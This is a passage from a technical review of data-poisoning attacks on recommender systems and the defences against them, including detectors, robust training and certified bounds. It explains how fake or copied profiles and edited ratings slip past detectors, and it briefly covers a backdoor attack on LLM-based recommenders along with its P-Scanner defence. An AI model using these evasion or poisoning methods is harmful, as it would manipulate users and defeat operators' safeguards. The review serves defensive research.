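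| Detector | Data | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | MovieLens-1M | 21.4% | 16.79% | 1% |
| CBS | MovieLens-1M | 95.0% | 1.59% | 37% |
| SemanticShield | MovieLens-1M | 100% | 0.07% | 93% |
| SemanticShield | MIND | 99.4% | 0.24% | 81% |
| SemanticShield | Amazon clothing | 99.7% | 0.51% | 66% |

These are strong results, but one in three accounts flagged on the clothing data was honest. If fakes were ten times rarer and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, precision on that data would fall to 16%.

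The researchers trained the language model on examples of the same six attacks. It also caught at least 96% of fakes from two attacks that weren't in its training data, so it had learned more than patterns specific to those six. But the researchers didn't test attacks adapted to SemanticShield itself. An obvious adaptation would be to copy a real person's history, whose items already make sense together, and add one target item. The first stage might detect the resemblance, but the language model would have little evidence that the profile was fake.

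The study also doesn't report whether removing the flagged accounts undid the promotion of the target items. It measures how often users' lists of 50 recommendations contained items they went on to choose. On MovieLens-1M, this was 34.65% without an attack, 34.34% under attack and 34.50% after SemanticShield's removals. Because the attack hardly affected accuracy, these figures give little indication of how well the defence protected users from the promoted items.

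#### Very small attacks

Feng, Yang and colleagues study attacks with few accounts that imitate ordinary behaviour in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*. Their detector, STOP, links users who have rated at least ten of the same items, then tries to separate lasting similarities from short-term coordination. It represents each account as a point and learns two spheres with the same centre. Honest accounts should lie between the spheres, so STOP flags points too close to the centre or too far from it.

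Tests of STOP covered seven attacks on MovieLens-1M and two smaller datasets, FilmTrust and Douban. In most tests, fakes made up 0.35%, 1% or 1.65% of accounts. Recall was almost always above 97%, and the false-positive rate never exceeded 1%, but precision could still be low in the smallest attacks. In one test on Douban with 0.35% fakes, STOP caught all ten fake accounts but also flagged about 11 honest users, a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

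STOP's recall fell to zero for four of the attacks on Douban when there were only three fake accounts. Feng and colleagues argue that such small attacks do no substantial damage, but they base this on overall recommendation accuracy, which may hide the promotion of a single obscure item.

The attacks imitate real users, but none adapts to STOP. The researchers also chose STOP's thresholds by checking its detection rate on simulated attacks with known fakes, which an operator with unlabelled data cannot do.

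Feng and colleagues also applied STOP to real data from Amazon, the Chinese review site Dianping and the retailer JD, where nobody knows which accounts are fake. It flagged 10 or 11 accounts in each of four datasets. One was a Dianping user who wrote detailed reviews of many restaurants but gave a five-star rating with only a brief comment about convenience. That could be a paid rating, or the user may have been in a hurry. They acknowledge that their warning signs can have innocent explanations and recommend checking them against the platform's logs.

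#### Copies of real people

Swarup and colleagues tested the kind of fake profile that would probably be hard for SemanticShield to detect. Each one copied a real user's items and ratings and added one to three target items. The detectors used account vectors produced by LightGCN, a graph recommender. On MovieLens-1M, their AUROC was at least 0.936 against template and machine-generated profiles, but between 0.48 and 0.51 against the copies.

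The test set contained 571 accounts, of which 27 were fake. One detector classified 91.4% of the accounts correctly, but judging by its other published scores, it caught only two of the fakes and wrongly flagged 24 genuine ones. Its recall was 7% and its precision 8%. Its probability estimates were also unreliable, so an operator couldn't have used them to tell that it was failing.

LightGCN uses only which items a person has rated, not the rating values. Swarup and colleagues prove that such omissions can make detection impossible. If the features a detector uses have the same distribution among fake and real accounts, no calculation on those features can tell the two groups apart, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Copied profiles nearly meet this condition, except for their target items.

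Despite this result, the copies can still be detected. Swarup and colleagues also calculated the largest Jaccard score between each account's raw list of items and any other account's list. This simple check had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 on three datasets. But a copied user is as similar to the copy as the copy is to them, so the check gives both almost the same score. In one MovieLens-1M test, there were 91 fake accounts and 90 real users whose closest match was a fake. An operator who deleted both members of every matching pair would remove about as many honest users as fakes.

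Registration dates might distinguish the copy from the original, unless the attacker bought an old account. An attacker could also combine two people's histories. If two people have each rated 100 items, with none in common, a fake profile made of 50 items from each has a Jaccard score of only 1/3 with either person. The experiments didn't include an attacker who adapted to the check this way.

Copied profiles were also easier to detect in some datasets than in others. The detectors that used LightGCN's vectors had an AUROC of about 0.81 on Amazon's musical instruments data and 0.85 on CiaoDVD, a set of film ratings. Neither catalogue size nor the number of ratings per user explained the differences, so a test on one dataset is a poor guide to performance on another.

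### Removing honest users

Detectors that look for unusual behaviour are likely to misjudge people with unusual tastes more often. SemanticShield's first stage selects accounts with many unpopular items, and RDMA gives high scores to people who disagree with others about obscure items. Suppose half of the 1,980 honest users flagged in the earlier example belong to a group of 3,000 silent-film fans. Deleting them would remove a third of the group, and the remaining fans would lose many of the people whose ratings are most useful to them.

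Wrongly flagging genuine users can also change other users' recommendations. Suppose X instead has ratings of 5, 5 and 3, which give it a mean of 4.33 and make it the fourth user's top recommendation. If a detector wrongly flags the two people who gave the 5s, deleting their accounts lowers the mean to 3. X then falls behind both A and B in the fourth user's recommendations, even though nobody has attacked the system.

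Giving suspicious accounts less weight reduces this effect. If each of the two 5s counts half as much as the 3, the mean is (2.5 + 2.5 + 3) / 2 = 4, and X stays on top. But if the two 5s were fake, X would still stay on top, and the attack would succeed. The right weight depends on how likely the accounts are to be fake and on whether discounting real ratings or counting fake ones does more harm. The next section describes some training methods that set such weights automatically.

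Automatic deletion could also let attackers get real users' profiles removed. Someone who wants to demote a film could copy the profiles of its real fans, so that a similarity check flags both the copies and the fans. If the operator deletes them all, the film loses its best ratings. None of these studies tests this attack, but the matching scores that Swarup and colleagues found suggest that it could work.

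### Edited ratings

A hijacked or bribed account has a real history. If the attacker changes only a few rating values, the account still contains the same items, has the same opening date and resembles the same users. SemanticShield's language model processes the items but not the ratings, so these changes don't affect its input. They don't affect the result of a Jaccard check either.

The theorem about missing features applies to edits that change only rating values. These edits leave LightGCN's account vector unchanged, so no detector that uses only that vector can detect them. They also don't affect a recommender that ignores rating values. The danger is greatest when the recommender uses the values but the detector doesn't.

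RDMA responds only weakly to edits. If an honest account with 166 ratings and an RDMA of about 0.003 changes its rating of item X from 3 to 5, while X's two other ratings remain at 3, its RDMA rises to about 0.006. An honest user with a few obscure favourites could easily score as high.

#### Timing

An unusual number of changes to one item in a short time could reveal a coordinated attack. Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to injected ratings. They predict the total of the ratings an item will receive in each period, then look for periods in which the actual total is far from the prediction. This method relies on attackers adding their profiles in a short burst, so spreading an attack over several months would make it harder to detect.

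To detect suspicious edits, the operator would also need a log of the old value, the new value and the time of the change. If the system overwrites a 3 with a 5 and keeps the original date, a burst of edits will not show up in the data. Login records could help identify a hijacked account, for example if someone signs in from a new device and immediately changes five old ratings.

Simulated timing can make a detector look better than it is. In the first version of Swarup and colleagues' copied profiles, the target items always came last and the timestamps were evenly spaced. A detector based on SASRec, which processes items in order, had an AUROC above 0.999. When the researchers gave each target item the position and time of the item it replaced, the AUROC fell to 0.90.

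#### Drift in item vectors

An operator could also adapt Shams and Leith's method to compare an item's vector before and after an edit. In the small example, the shift from editing X's rating would be easy to see, but an honest person who changed their mind would cause the same shift. A single edit hardly moves a popular item's vector, so the operator would have to look at the combined effect of many edits.

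Timing and drift together still can't establish a motive. Owners of the recalled pushchair would also have produced a burst of edits and a clear shift, and a system that automatically rejected such changes would have kept recommending the pushchair.

A hijacked account has a real owner, so the service could hold back a suspicious edit until the owner confirms it through an email address or phone number registered before the edit. This wouldn't stop an owner who had taken a bribe.

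#### No direct test

None of these studies tests whether a detector can find edited ratings, and no published test appears to exist as of October 2026. Feng and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers cannot interfere with honest users' accounts. Swarup and colleagues copy profiles into new accounts, and the other studies also inject new profiles.

It is difficult to test whether a detector can recognize malicious edits to existing ratings using the usual datasets. MovieLens records one value and one time for each rating, with no history of earlier values. Researchers could simulate malicious edits by changing a few ratings in real profiles, but they would have no honest edits to compare them with. To estimate a false-positive rate, they would need logs from a service that records how often its users change their ratings, by how much and when.

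## Training recommenders to resist injected ratings

An operator who cannot tell which ratings are fake can keep them all and train the model so that a few ratings have less effect. Wang, Yu and colleagues call this robust training in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) and distinguish it from filtering the data before training.

### Robust losses

Ordinary matrix factorisation minimises squared errors, so a rating pulls harder on an item's vector the further it is from the prediction. An operator can minimise absolute errors instead:

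sum of |actual rating − inner product of user vector and item vector|.

A rating far from the predicted score then has no more influence on it than a near one. If every rater's vector is 1, the best score for an item is the median of its ratings rather than their mean. In the small example, A has a score of 3.5, and under the mean, X overtakes it when one of X's three ratings changes from 3 to 5. The median of 3, 3 and 5 is still 3, so this edit doesn't change X's score under the new loss.

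| Ratings of X | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 5 | 3.67 | 3 |
| 3, 5, 5 | 4.33 | 5 |
| 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.14 | 5 |

The median's protection ends abruptly once half the ratings are false. A second edit moves the median to 5, further than it moves the mean. For a film with 270 ratings of 3, an attacker would need 135 edits instead of 68.

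The median's robustness also depends on honest raters agreeing. If X's ratings are 1, 3 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. Changing the 1 to a 5 raises the mean to 4.33 but the median to 5, so here a single edit has more effect under the robust loss.

The loss is also vulnerable to unusual accounts, because it gives more weight to those with larger vectors. One fake account with the vector 4 outweighs three honest ones with the vector 1. If the fake account rates X at 1, X's vector falls to 0.25, compared with 0.68 under squared errors. An attacker could get such a vector by giving 5s to films most people dislike.

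The Huber loss is a compromise. For an error e, it is

e²/2 if |e| ≤ δ, and δ|e| − δ²/2 otherwise.

Small errors count as usual, and δ limits the influence of large ones. With δ = 0.5, changing one rating to 5 moves X's score to 3.25, so A still ranks first. With δ = 1, X's score rises to 3.5 and ties with A's.

### Perturbing the learned vectors

Cheng and colleagues report that He and colleagues found in 2018 that deliberately harmful noise damaged a matrix factorisation model more than random noise did. The defence that grew out of this work, adversarial personalised ranking (APR), trains a model to perform well even after the worst small change to its vectors:

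minimise L(Θ) + λ × (maximum of L(Θ + Δ) over all changes Δ no larger than ε).

Θ stands for all the user and item vectors, L is the training error, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

A simplified version with squared errors shows what this does to X. Suppose the raters' vectors stay at 1 and Δ can move X's vector separately for each rating. The worst move is always away from the rating, so it adds ε to the size of every error. With λ = 1, the objective becomes, apart from a constant,

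2 × sum of errors² + 2ε × sum of |errors|.

This loss combines the losses that give the mean and the median. With ε = 0.5, two fake 5s raise X to 3.75 instead of 3.8, so X still beats A. Reducing X to a tie would require ε = 3, which is large on a 1-to-5 scale.

Resistance to Δ therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to fake accounts. The training protects recommendations against small shifts around the learned vectors, but fake ratings help determine those vectors and can move an obscure item's vector much further than ε. The model is also trained to fit a fake 5 like any other rating, even under the worst change to the vectors.

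#### Results against fake profiles

In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested APR and their own variant, VAT, which varies the size of the perturbation by user. They used Gowalla, a dataset of 29,858 users checking in at 40,981 places. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested another variant, PamaCF, which perturbs longer user vectors more. The attackers added fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, about 300 accounts, to promote five places that had not appeared in any user's top 50 recommendations. The table converts the hit ratios for matrix factorisation into the average number of users who were recommended a target place.

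| Attack | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random profiles | 44 | 60 | 36 | 21 |
| Bandwagon profiles | 36 | 55 | 30 | 19 |
| Huang and colleagues' optimised profiles | 60 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Rev, a two-level optimised attack | 73 | 78 | 31 | 24 |

APR worked well against one attack but gave no visible protection against the other three. Those three attacks scored higher with APR than with no defence, but the differences are within the variation between runs, so they don't show that APR helped the attacks. PamaCF gave the best protection against all four. However, even with no defence, the attacks put the target places on few lists compared with the average place, which appears on about 36.

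LightGCN, the graph recommender, was harder to protect on a dataset of Yelp businesses. The Rev attack put a target business on the lists of about 558 of the 31,668 users. VAT reduced this to 294, still seven times as many as an average business reaches. A method that tries to remove noisy interactions raised the number to almost 1,900.

None of the adversarial methods reduced accuracy on Gowalla. The standard measure for the top 20 places rose from 11.4% for plain matrix factorisation to 13.1% with APR, 13.4% with VAT and 13.5% with PamaCF. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the perturbations correct vectors that fit the training data too closely. If so, part of the gain is ordinary regularisation, unrelated to attacks.

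VAT's design is based on a finding that attacks mostly affect users whose past behaviour the model already fits well, so those users should get the largest perturbations. The printed formula gives them the smallest. It multiplies the perturbation by 0.12 for a user whose training error is half the average, and by 0.88 for one whose error is 1.5 times the average. The code may differ, but anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should check the formula's sign.

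Zhang and colleagues also adapted Huang and colleagues' attack to the defences and report that VAT did better against the adapted version than against the original. If this means the adapted attack achieved less, it is weak reassurance, because an attacker who knows the defence can still use the original attack.

#### What the theorems cover

The PamaCF paper also proves that adversarial training gives a lower error than ordinary training after the same number of rounds, with or without fake users. The proof concerns a simplified system with one item, which each user either likes or dislikes. The improvement depends on the factor

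(1 + λ) / (1 − ηλε / length of the user's vector),

where η is the learning rate. This factor exceeds 1 even when ε is 0, because adding a second copy of the loss makes every update larger. Part of the proven advantage is therefore faster training, which an operator could also get by raising the learning rate. The theorem compares two ways of training on the same poisoned data, and it doesn't limit how far the fake users can move a recommendation.

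### Training with simulated users

The survey *Robust Recommender System* (2023) distinguishes methods that perturb parameters from those that add or change user profiles. The most direct version of the second approach would be

minimise over training methods the maximum over fake profiles F of (error for real users after training on the real data and F).

This matches the threat much better, but it takes a lot of computation because the operator would have to solve the attacker's two-level problem repeatedly while training the model.

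Adversarial poisoning training (APT), which the survey describes as fighting "fire with fire", instead adds artificial users who help the model:

minimise over Θ and F the training error on the real data and F together.

Helpful ratings dilute fake ones. If two fake 5s have raised X's average to 3.8, three helpful accounts that rate X at 3 lower it to 3.5, the same as A's. The operator has to know that 3 is the right rating, however. Artificial users fitted to the poisoned data would tend to rate X near 3.8, which would leave its average almost unchanged.

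### Weighting users by suspicion

A recommender can also learn whom to trust while it learns what to recommend. GraphRfi, a graph recommender with a built-in fraud detector, minimises

average over ratings of [P(user is genuine) × (predicted rating − actual rating)²] + λ × average over users of [−log P(user's label)].

The detector supplies the probabilities, and the second term trains it on accounts already labelled genuine or fake. If the three honest raters of X each have a weight of 0.9 and two fake accounts that gave it a 5 each have a weight of 0.2, X's score is 3.26. If the detector gives all five accounts equal weight, the score is 3.8, the same as with no defence.

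*Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) introduces MetaC, an attack that takes GraphRfi's training into account. The attacker knows all the data and the algorithm, and optimises both the items that each fake user rates and the ratings themselves. The operator has correctly labelled 30% of the fake users but labelled the rest genuine. As training continued, GraphRfi's detector learned these labelling mistakes, and its estimated probability that the mislabelled users were fake fell almost to the level for genuine users.

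Lai and colleagues' alternative, PDR, treats every label as uncertain. A user labelled genuine starts with a 20% probability of being fake. The detector then makes its own estimate from the user's ratings, and the training objective becomes

average over ratings of [estimated P(user is genuine) × (predicted rating − actual rating)²] + λ × L_IP,

where L_IP ties the estimates to the starting probabilities without forcing them to match. When the detector is confident, the system moves the starting probability slightly towards its estimate. For example, an estimate of 90% raises the 20% to 23.5%.

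The table shows the share of users whose top ten recommendations included a target item when there was one fake user for every 100 real ones. The recommender is matrix factorisation, and "fixed labels" means a detector that treats the labels as correct, as GraphRfi's does.

| Data and attack | Before attack | No defence | Fixed labels | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, Huang and colleagues' attack | 21.4% | 30.2% | 26.5% | 25.2% |
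| Yelp, MetaC | 21.4% | 70.1% | 33.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon films, Huang and colleagues' attack | 18.3% | 35.2% | 28.2% | 20.0% |
| Amazon films, MetaC | 18.3% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 53.9% |

PDR always performed best of the three, but it prevented little of the damage from MetaC on the film data. On Yelp, most of the protection came from having a detector at all, since PDR improved on fixed labels by only three points.

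The film percentages cover only five randomly chosen targets. The Amazon data contain 71,187 items, so an average item would be on about 0.01% of ten-item lists. The figure before any attack was 18.3%, which means that at least one target was already on a large share of lists. One target on every list would by itself give 20%, so differences of about 20 points may reflect a change in how often one film was recommended.

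Lai and colleagues optimised MetaC against GraphRfi and plain matrix factorisation, but apparently not against PDR, so the results don't show how well PDR would resist an attack optimised against it. They also don't report how much PDR reduces accuracy. They found that deleting known fake accounts sometimes worked worse than keeping them at a low weight, because the detector lost examples to learn from.

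### Holding a reference ranking fixed

FINEST, the 2024 method by Oh and colleagues, tries to keep everyone's lists stable when a small part of the data changes. It fine-tunes a recommender that predicts the next item in a user's history:

1. Use the trained model to produce a reference ranking for every training case.
2. In each round, pick 1% of the interactions at random. Delete each one, replace its item with the least popular item in the catalogue, or insert that item just before it.
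3. Calculate the usual error in predicting the next item on the disturbed data.
4. Calculate a penalty for departing from the reference rankings.
5. Update the model to reduce the error plus λ times the penalty, and return to step 2 for a total of 50 rounds.

If s(k) is the model's current score for the item in place k of the reference ranking, the penalty for one case is

sum for k = 1 to K−1 of max(s(k+1) − s(k) + 0.1, 0) + sum for k = 1 to K of max(s(k+K) − s(k) + 0.1, 0).

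The first sum keeps the top K items in order, and the second keeps them above the next K. In the experiments, the penalty used the top 200 items.

To test stability, Oh and colleagues deleted 0.1% of the training interactions, using CASPER to choose damaging ones. They compared FINEST with adapted versions of APT and ACAE. The adapted ACAE adds harmful noise to the vectors of the user's past items. The table gives the average Jaccard scores between the old and new top-ten lists on Foursquare.

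| Model | No fine-tuning | ACAE | APT | FINEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiSASRec | 0.284 | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.650 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.357 | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.506 |
| LSTM | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.217 |

For TiSASRec, this is roughly an increase from four shared items out of ten to eight. Even with FINEST, LSTM's lists shared only about four. The other two methods barely helped, which is further evidence that resistance to noise in the vectors doesn't carry over to changes in the data.

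Accuracy rose slightly. On the LastFM data, the share of cases in which the user's next song was in the top ten went from 27.7% to 29.9% for TiSASRec, from 31.8% to 34.3% for BERT4Rec and from 23.5% to 25.2% for LSTM. Oh and colleagues attribute the gains to the random disturbances, which give the model more varied examples to learn from. Disturbing too many interactions or setting λ too high reduced accuracy.

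#### A poisoned reference

If the attack happens before step 1, FINEST could preserve its effect. Suppose someone edited a rating to put X above A. The reference ranking is then X, A, B, and fine-tuning penalises any return to the original order. Correcting the false rating later might not bring A back to the top.

Oh and colleagues assume that the operator has all the training data and the model but doesn't know which interactions have changed. Their stated goal is to make recommendation lists match those from the original data, and they don't discuss references learned from poisoned data. They require the reference model to be about as accurate as the best available models, but a promotion attack can leave average accuracy almost unchanged.

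The results suggest that the compared models shared one set of reference rankings. If each model had preserved its own rankings, TiSASRec's two lists would probably still have had only about four items in common. To get the same benefit against an attack, an operator would therefore need rankings from before the attack began, and often won't know when that was.

Another gap in the penalty is that it contains only the scores of items near the top of the reference ranking, so an item from outside that range can rise to first place without increasing the penalty. With K = 1 in the small example, the penalty compares only A and B, so it stays at 0 when X climbs from 3.0 to 3.67 and overtakes both. The ordinary prediction error may keep such an item from rising, but the main stability tables cover deletions, not attempts to promote an obscure item.

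### What resistance costs

The tests behind these accuracy figures, which show no apparent loss from robust training, left out many of the users and products most likely to lose accuracy. Zhang and colleagues removed users and items with fewer than ten interactions, and Oh and colleagues removed users with fewer than ten. Both sets of tests therefore excluded new users, and the first also excluded items such as a new film with three ratings.

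A recommender that uses the median responds more slowly when owners lower their ratings. Using the mean, the shop stopped recommending the recalled pushchair after 46 owners had lowered theirs, but it would take 135 with the median.

The median can similarly hide minority tastes. If seven people give a film a 3 and three give it a 5, its mean is 3.6, which ranks it above A. But its median is 3, so the three higher ratings have no effect. A model with longer vectors could learn that those three people belong to a separate group and recommend the film to people like them, if it had enough ratings from the group.

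Oh and colleagues acknowledge the problem for new users, whose recommendation lists should change after almost every interaction. An operator could apply the reference penalty only to users with long histories, but that would leave new users exposed to injected ratings.

No loss function can avoid this conflict when honest and fake ratings look the same. If three honest ratings of 5 are enough to lift a new film to the top of someone's list, three fake ones from similar accounts will do it too. Giving suspicious users less weight can do better, but only to the extent that something else about the accounts distinguishes attackers from honest users.

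### Language-model recommenders

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRec, which uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraudster and gives suspicious users less weight in training. LoRec follows the same idea as GraphRfi but replaces some labelled examples with the language model's general knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a related detector, LLM4Dec, with matrix factorisation on the news dataset MIND. Bandwagon profiles put a target article on the lists of about 240 of 141,920 users without a defence, 118 with LLM4Dec and 45 with VAT. LLM4Dec, which was trained on random profiles, did slightly better than VAT against them. It left accuracy almost unchanged, at 1.20%.

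Recommenders built on language models can also learn false associations from the text that describes items. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) presents an attack that poisons the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that changes the model's output when it appears. The proposed defence, P-Scanner, is a language model fine-tuned on examples that another program generates to spot poisoned item titles. The paper reports that the defence works on three datasets. The same researchers designed the attack and the defence, so an independent attack would be a stronger test. Like SemanticShield, P-Scanner can't detect edited ratings.

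### Attacks on a single user

The tests of VAT, PamaCF and PDR all measure whether fake users can promote chosen items. FINEST's tests come closer to measuring stability for users, but they average the overlap across all users' lists, and the deleted interactions were not chosen to harm any particular user. None of these studies searches for the ratings that cause the largest Hellinger distance for one target user.

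Success against promotion does not reliably predict success in that case. When X's honest ratings are 1, 3 and 5, changing the 1 to a 5 at beta = 1 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.23 for the fourth user if the system uses the mean, and 0.34 if it uses the median. But when the honest ratings are all 3, the median completely blocks the same kind of edit. An average over many items could therefore show an improvement even if some users became easier to manipulate.

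An auditor could find out by searching for the most damaging ratings against the same recommender with and without the defence. This would be much slower than the search described earlier, because each combination of ratings would need a complete training run with the defence.

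## Provable limits on a manipulator's influence

Tests of robust training show how a recommender performed against particular attacks, but an attacker can always design another. A provable guarantee covers every attack that stays within stated limits, such as a maximum number of fake accounts. Researchers have proved bounds on how many items an attack can remove from a list, how much it can distort predictions on average, and how much damage each account can do. Adding randomness to the recommendations gives two further bounds.

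### Votes among many recommenders

A small random sample of users has a good chance of containing no fakes. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, use this fact to turn any recommendation algorithm into a voting system:

1. Draw s users at random and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Use it to recommend one item to each user in the sample.
3. Repeat these two steps, 100,000 times in the main experiments.
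4. Show each user the ten items with the most votes.

For each user, PORE then certifies a number r such that at least r of the ten items stay on the list whatever ratings e fake users give. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the data and the algorithm, and even if each fake user rates the whole catalogue.

#### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose a service has 6,040 real users, as in MovieLens-1M, and 60 fake ones. Only samples that include the target user produce votes for that user. If each sample contains s = 50 users, about 61% of these samples contain no fakes, and the recommenders trained on them vote as they would have without the attack. In the worst case, the other 39% all vote as the attacker wants.

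Let t be the share of the target user's samples that contain no fakes, and v the share of votes that an item receives without an attack. Under attack the item keeps at least tv of the votes, so all other items together have at most 1 − tv. To push it off a list of ten, ten other items would each need at least tv. That is impossible if

10tv > 1 − tv, which means v > 1/(11t).

This is a special case of Jia and colleagues' theorem, which also covers several items at once and can use the competing items' actual votes. The table applies it to 60 fake users.

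| Users per sample | Samples without fakes | Votes an item needs for a guaranteed place |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 15% |
| 200 | 14% | 67% |
| 500 | 0.6% | No share is enough |

Smaller samples of users make the system more robust to attacks but leave each recommender less data to learn from. Fifty average users supply about 8,300 ratings, or roughly two per film.

#### The certified results

Jia and colleagues measure certified precision, the share of a user's ten recommendations that are sure to be films the user went on to rate, whatever the attack. They present these results only as charts, but the inequality above limits how high they can be. No item can be guaranteed a place once t falls below 1/11. With the default samples of 500 users for MovieLens-1M and 200 for MovieLens-100K, PORE therefore can't certify anything against more than 27 and 10 fake users respectively, which is 0.4%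 and 1.1% of the number of real users. Huang and colleagues' attacks on neural recommenders used 302 and 47 fake users.

Voting reduces accuracy little, if at all, when nobody attacks. On MovieLens-1M, precision fell from 27.0% to 26.3% for a method that compares items, and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% for Bayesian personalised ranking, which learns to rank items a user chose above the rest. Those tests used samples of 1,000 users, for which the ceiling is only 13 fakes. Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy at the other sample sizes they tried.

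Much smaller samples would raise the ceiling but make vote shares harder to estimate. With 50 users per sample, each person appears in only about 830 of the 100,000 samples. PORE estimates the shares from those appearances and has to allow for enough chance error that all the certificates are correct with 99.9% probability. In practice, an item would therefore need well over 15% of the votes.

The generalisation of an earlier voting guarantee for classifiers did worse than PORE. It treats each competing item separately, although the attacker's votes must be split among the items. On the larger MovieLens-10M dataset, its certified precision fell to zero with a single fake user, while PORE's stayed above zero.

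#### What PORE leaves open

A certificate guarantees that items won't drop off a list, but not that new ones can't be added. If nine of every user's ten recommendations were certified, an attacker could still put the same product on every list. Jia and colleagues leave limits on promoting items this way for future work.

The calculation also assumes that the initial ratings are clean. If they already include fake profiles, the certified list may be the result of an attack. Because e is the total number of fake profiles present, an attacker who adds ten a week exceeds the ceiling of 27 in the third week unless the operator removes some.

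The theorem assumes that genuine users' ratings stay the same, but its argument extends to edited ratings. An edited account can take votes from an item as well as give votes to its rivals. If a share d of the target user's samples contains an edited account, the item keeps at least v − d of the votes, and its place is safe if v > d + 1/11. For 60 edited accounts and samples of 50, d is 39%, so an item needs 48% of the votes instead of 15%.

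Certified methods have not become a standard defence. A year after PORE, Zhang and colleagues still described detection and adversarial training as the two mainstream approaches. It is unclear whether anyone had certified a recommender against promotion attacks by October 2026.

### Predictions that learn from their mistakes

PORE limits how much manipulation can change a recommendation list. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009), Yan and Van Roy instead prove a limit on the average distortion of predicted ratings, for a class of algorithms they call linear.

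These algorithms assign a probability to every complete set of ratings that a person might give the catalogue. To predict a user's next rating, they keep only the possibilities consistent with the ratings the user has already given, and reweight them accordingly. An algorithm is linear if combining two groups of accounts simply averages their probabilities, weighted by the size of each group. If a share r of accounts is fake,

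P(all accounts) = (1 − r) × P(honest accounts) + r × P(fake accounts).

An example is kernel density estimation, in which each account adds some probability to sets of ratings similar to its own. Yan and Van Roy prove that every linear algorithm has this form.

Their theorem measures the distortion of one prediction by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prediction based on honest accounts to the prediction based on all accounts. Averaged over the first n items that the target user rates,

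distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1 / (1 − r)).

n counts only the target user's own ratings, not all the honest ratings in the data. The limit applies even if the attackers coordinate and know every honest rating.

#### Why distortion fades

P(all accounts) is at least (1 − r) × P(honest accounts), because fake accounts can only add to it. For every set of ratings, the honest probability is therefore at most 1/(1 − r) times the combined probability, so the divergence between the two distributions is at most ln(1/(1 − r)).

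Second, by the chain rule, this divergence equals the sum of the expected divergences of the individual predictions, made one after another. The total distortion that fake accounts can cause across everything the user will ever rate therefore has a fixed limit. If 10% of accounts are fake, the limit is 0.105 nats, whether the user rates 5 films or 500. Whenever the fakes cause a wrong prediction, the user's actual rating is evidence against them and reduces their weight in later predictions.

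The theorem also limits the root mean squared change in predicted ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, to

√( ln(1 / (1 − r)) / 2n ).

If 10% of accounts are fake, this falls below 0.05 (0.2 stars on a scale from 1 to 5) after 22 ratings. If half are fake, it takes 139 ratings.

#### Why nearest neighbours lack this protection

Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which a neighbour method never recovers. All honest users like the odd-numbered products and dislike the even-numbered ones. The products come in pairs, and each honest user has rated only some pairs. The attacker copies each honest profile and fills in the copy's unrated pairs with the opposite ratings.

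The system looks for people who agree with the target user on as many products as possible. Suppose the user has rated the first ten products and the system is predicting the eleventh. Three groups of equal size match the user on all ten: honest people who rated the eleventh product, the copies of those people, and the copies of people who skipped it. The third group gives the wrong rating, so the system predicts 2/3 instead of 1.

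Once the user rates the eleventh product, those copies no longer match perfectly, and the system predicts the twelfth correctly. But at the thirteenth, another third of the neighbours are wrong. The root mean squared distortion stays at 0.24 however many products the user rates. For a linear algorithm with the same share of fakes, the limit on distortion drops below 0.24 after seven ratings.

Yan and Van Roy also tested three algorithms on Netflix ratings, with 4,000 honest users and enough fake users to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the accounts. The fake users promoted half of the 500 films. Kernel density estimation and naive Bayes stayed within the limit, while the neighbour method far exceeded it. Naive Bayes did so even though its guarantee holds only approximately as the data grow and assumes that the fake users draw their ratings from a fixed distribution. It also predicted more accurately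 than the neighbour method for users with long histories. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that none of their algorithms was as accurate as Netflix's own.

#### Averages over products and users

Yan and Van Roy note that the guarantee doesn't cover any particular product. They suggest that a service could keep distortion low by asking new users to rate 21 products before it recommends anything. But fake profiles that copy honest users' ratings on every product except one target will look honest through all 21 ratings, and can then concentrate all the distortion the guarantee allows on that target.

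The limit is also an average over users whose ratings follow the system's own honest predictions, so an attack on a minority can succeed without exceeding it. Suppose 1% of honest users like silent films, and 10% of all accounts are fakes that copy their tastes and add a 5 for X. Genuine fans then make up 0.9% of all accounts. Once a user's ratings identify them as a fan, the fakes supply 10/10.9, or 92%, of the relevant evidence about X. The average distortion still stays within the limit because the other 99% of honest users are unaffected.

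The first step of the proof fails if an attacker edits ratings in honest accounts instead of adding fake accounts. Some of the original probability can then disappear, and the same bound on the divergence no longer holds.

The theorem also does not cover the matrix factorisation in the small example. Two new ratings of 5 move X from 3.0 to 3.8 however many accounts the service has, because the model leaves out people who haven't rated X. A linear algorithm includes them, which makes obscure products harder to promote but also slower to gain from honest praise.

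### Influence that an account has to earn

A system can also record which accounts have helped a particular user. *The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) lets each account change that user's predictions only as far as its record justifies.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, describes a system that records how much an account's rating of an item changes the prediction for the target user. If the target user later rates the item, the account gains credit if its rating improved the prediction and loses credit if it made the prediction worse. The damage the account can do on each new item is at most its accumulated credit plus a starting allowance of c/n.

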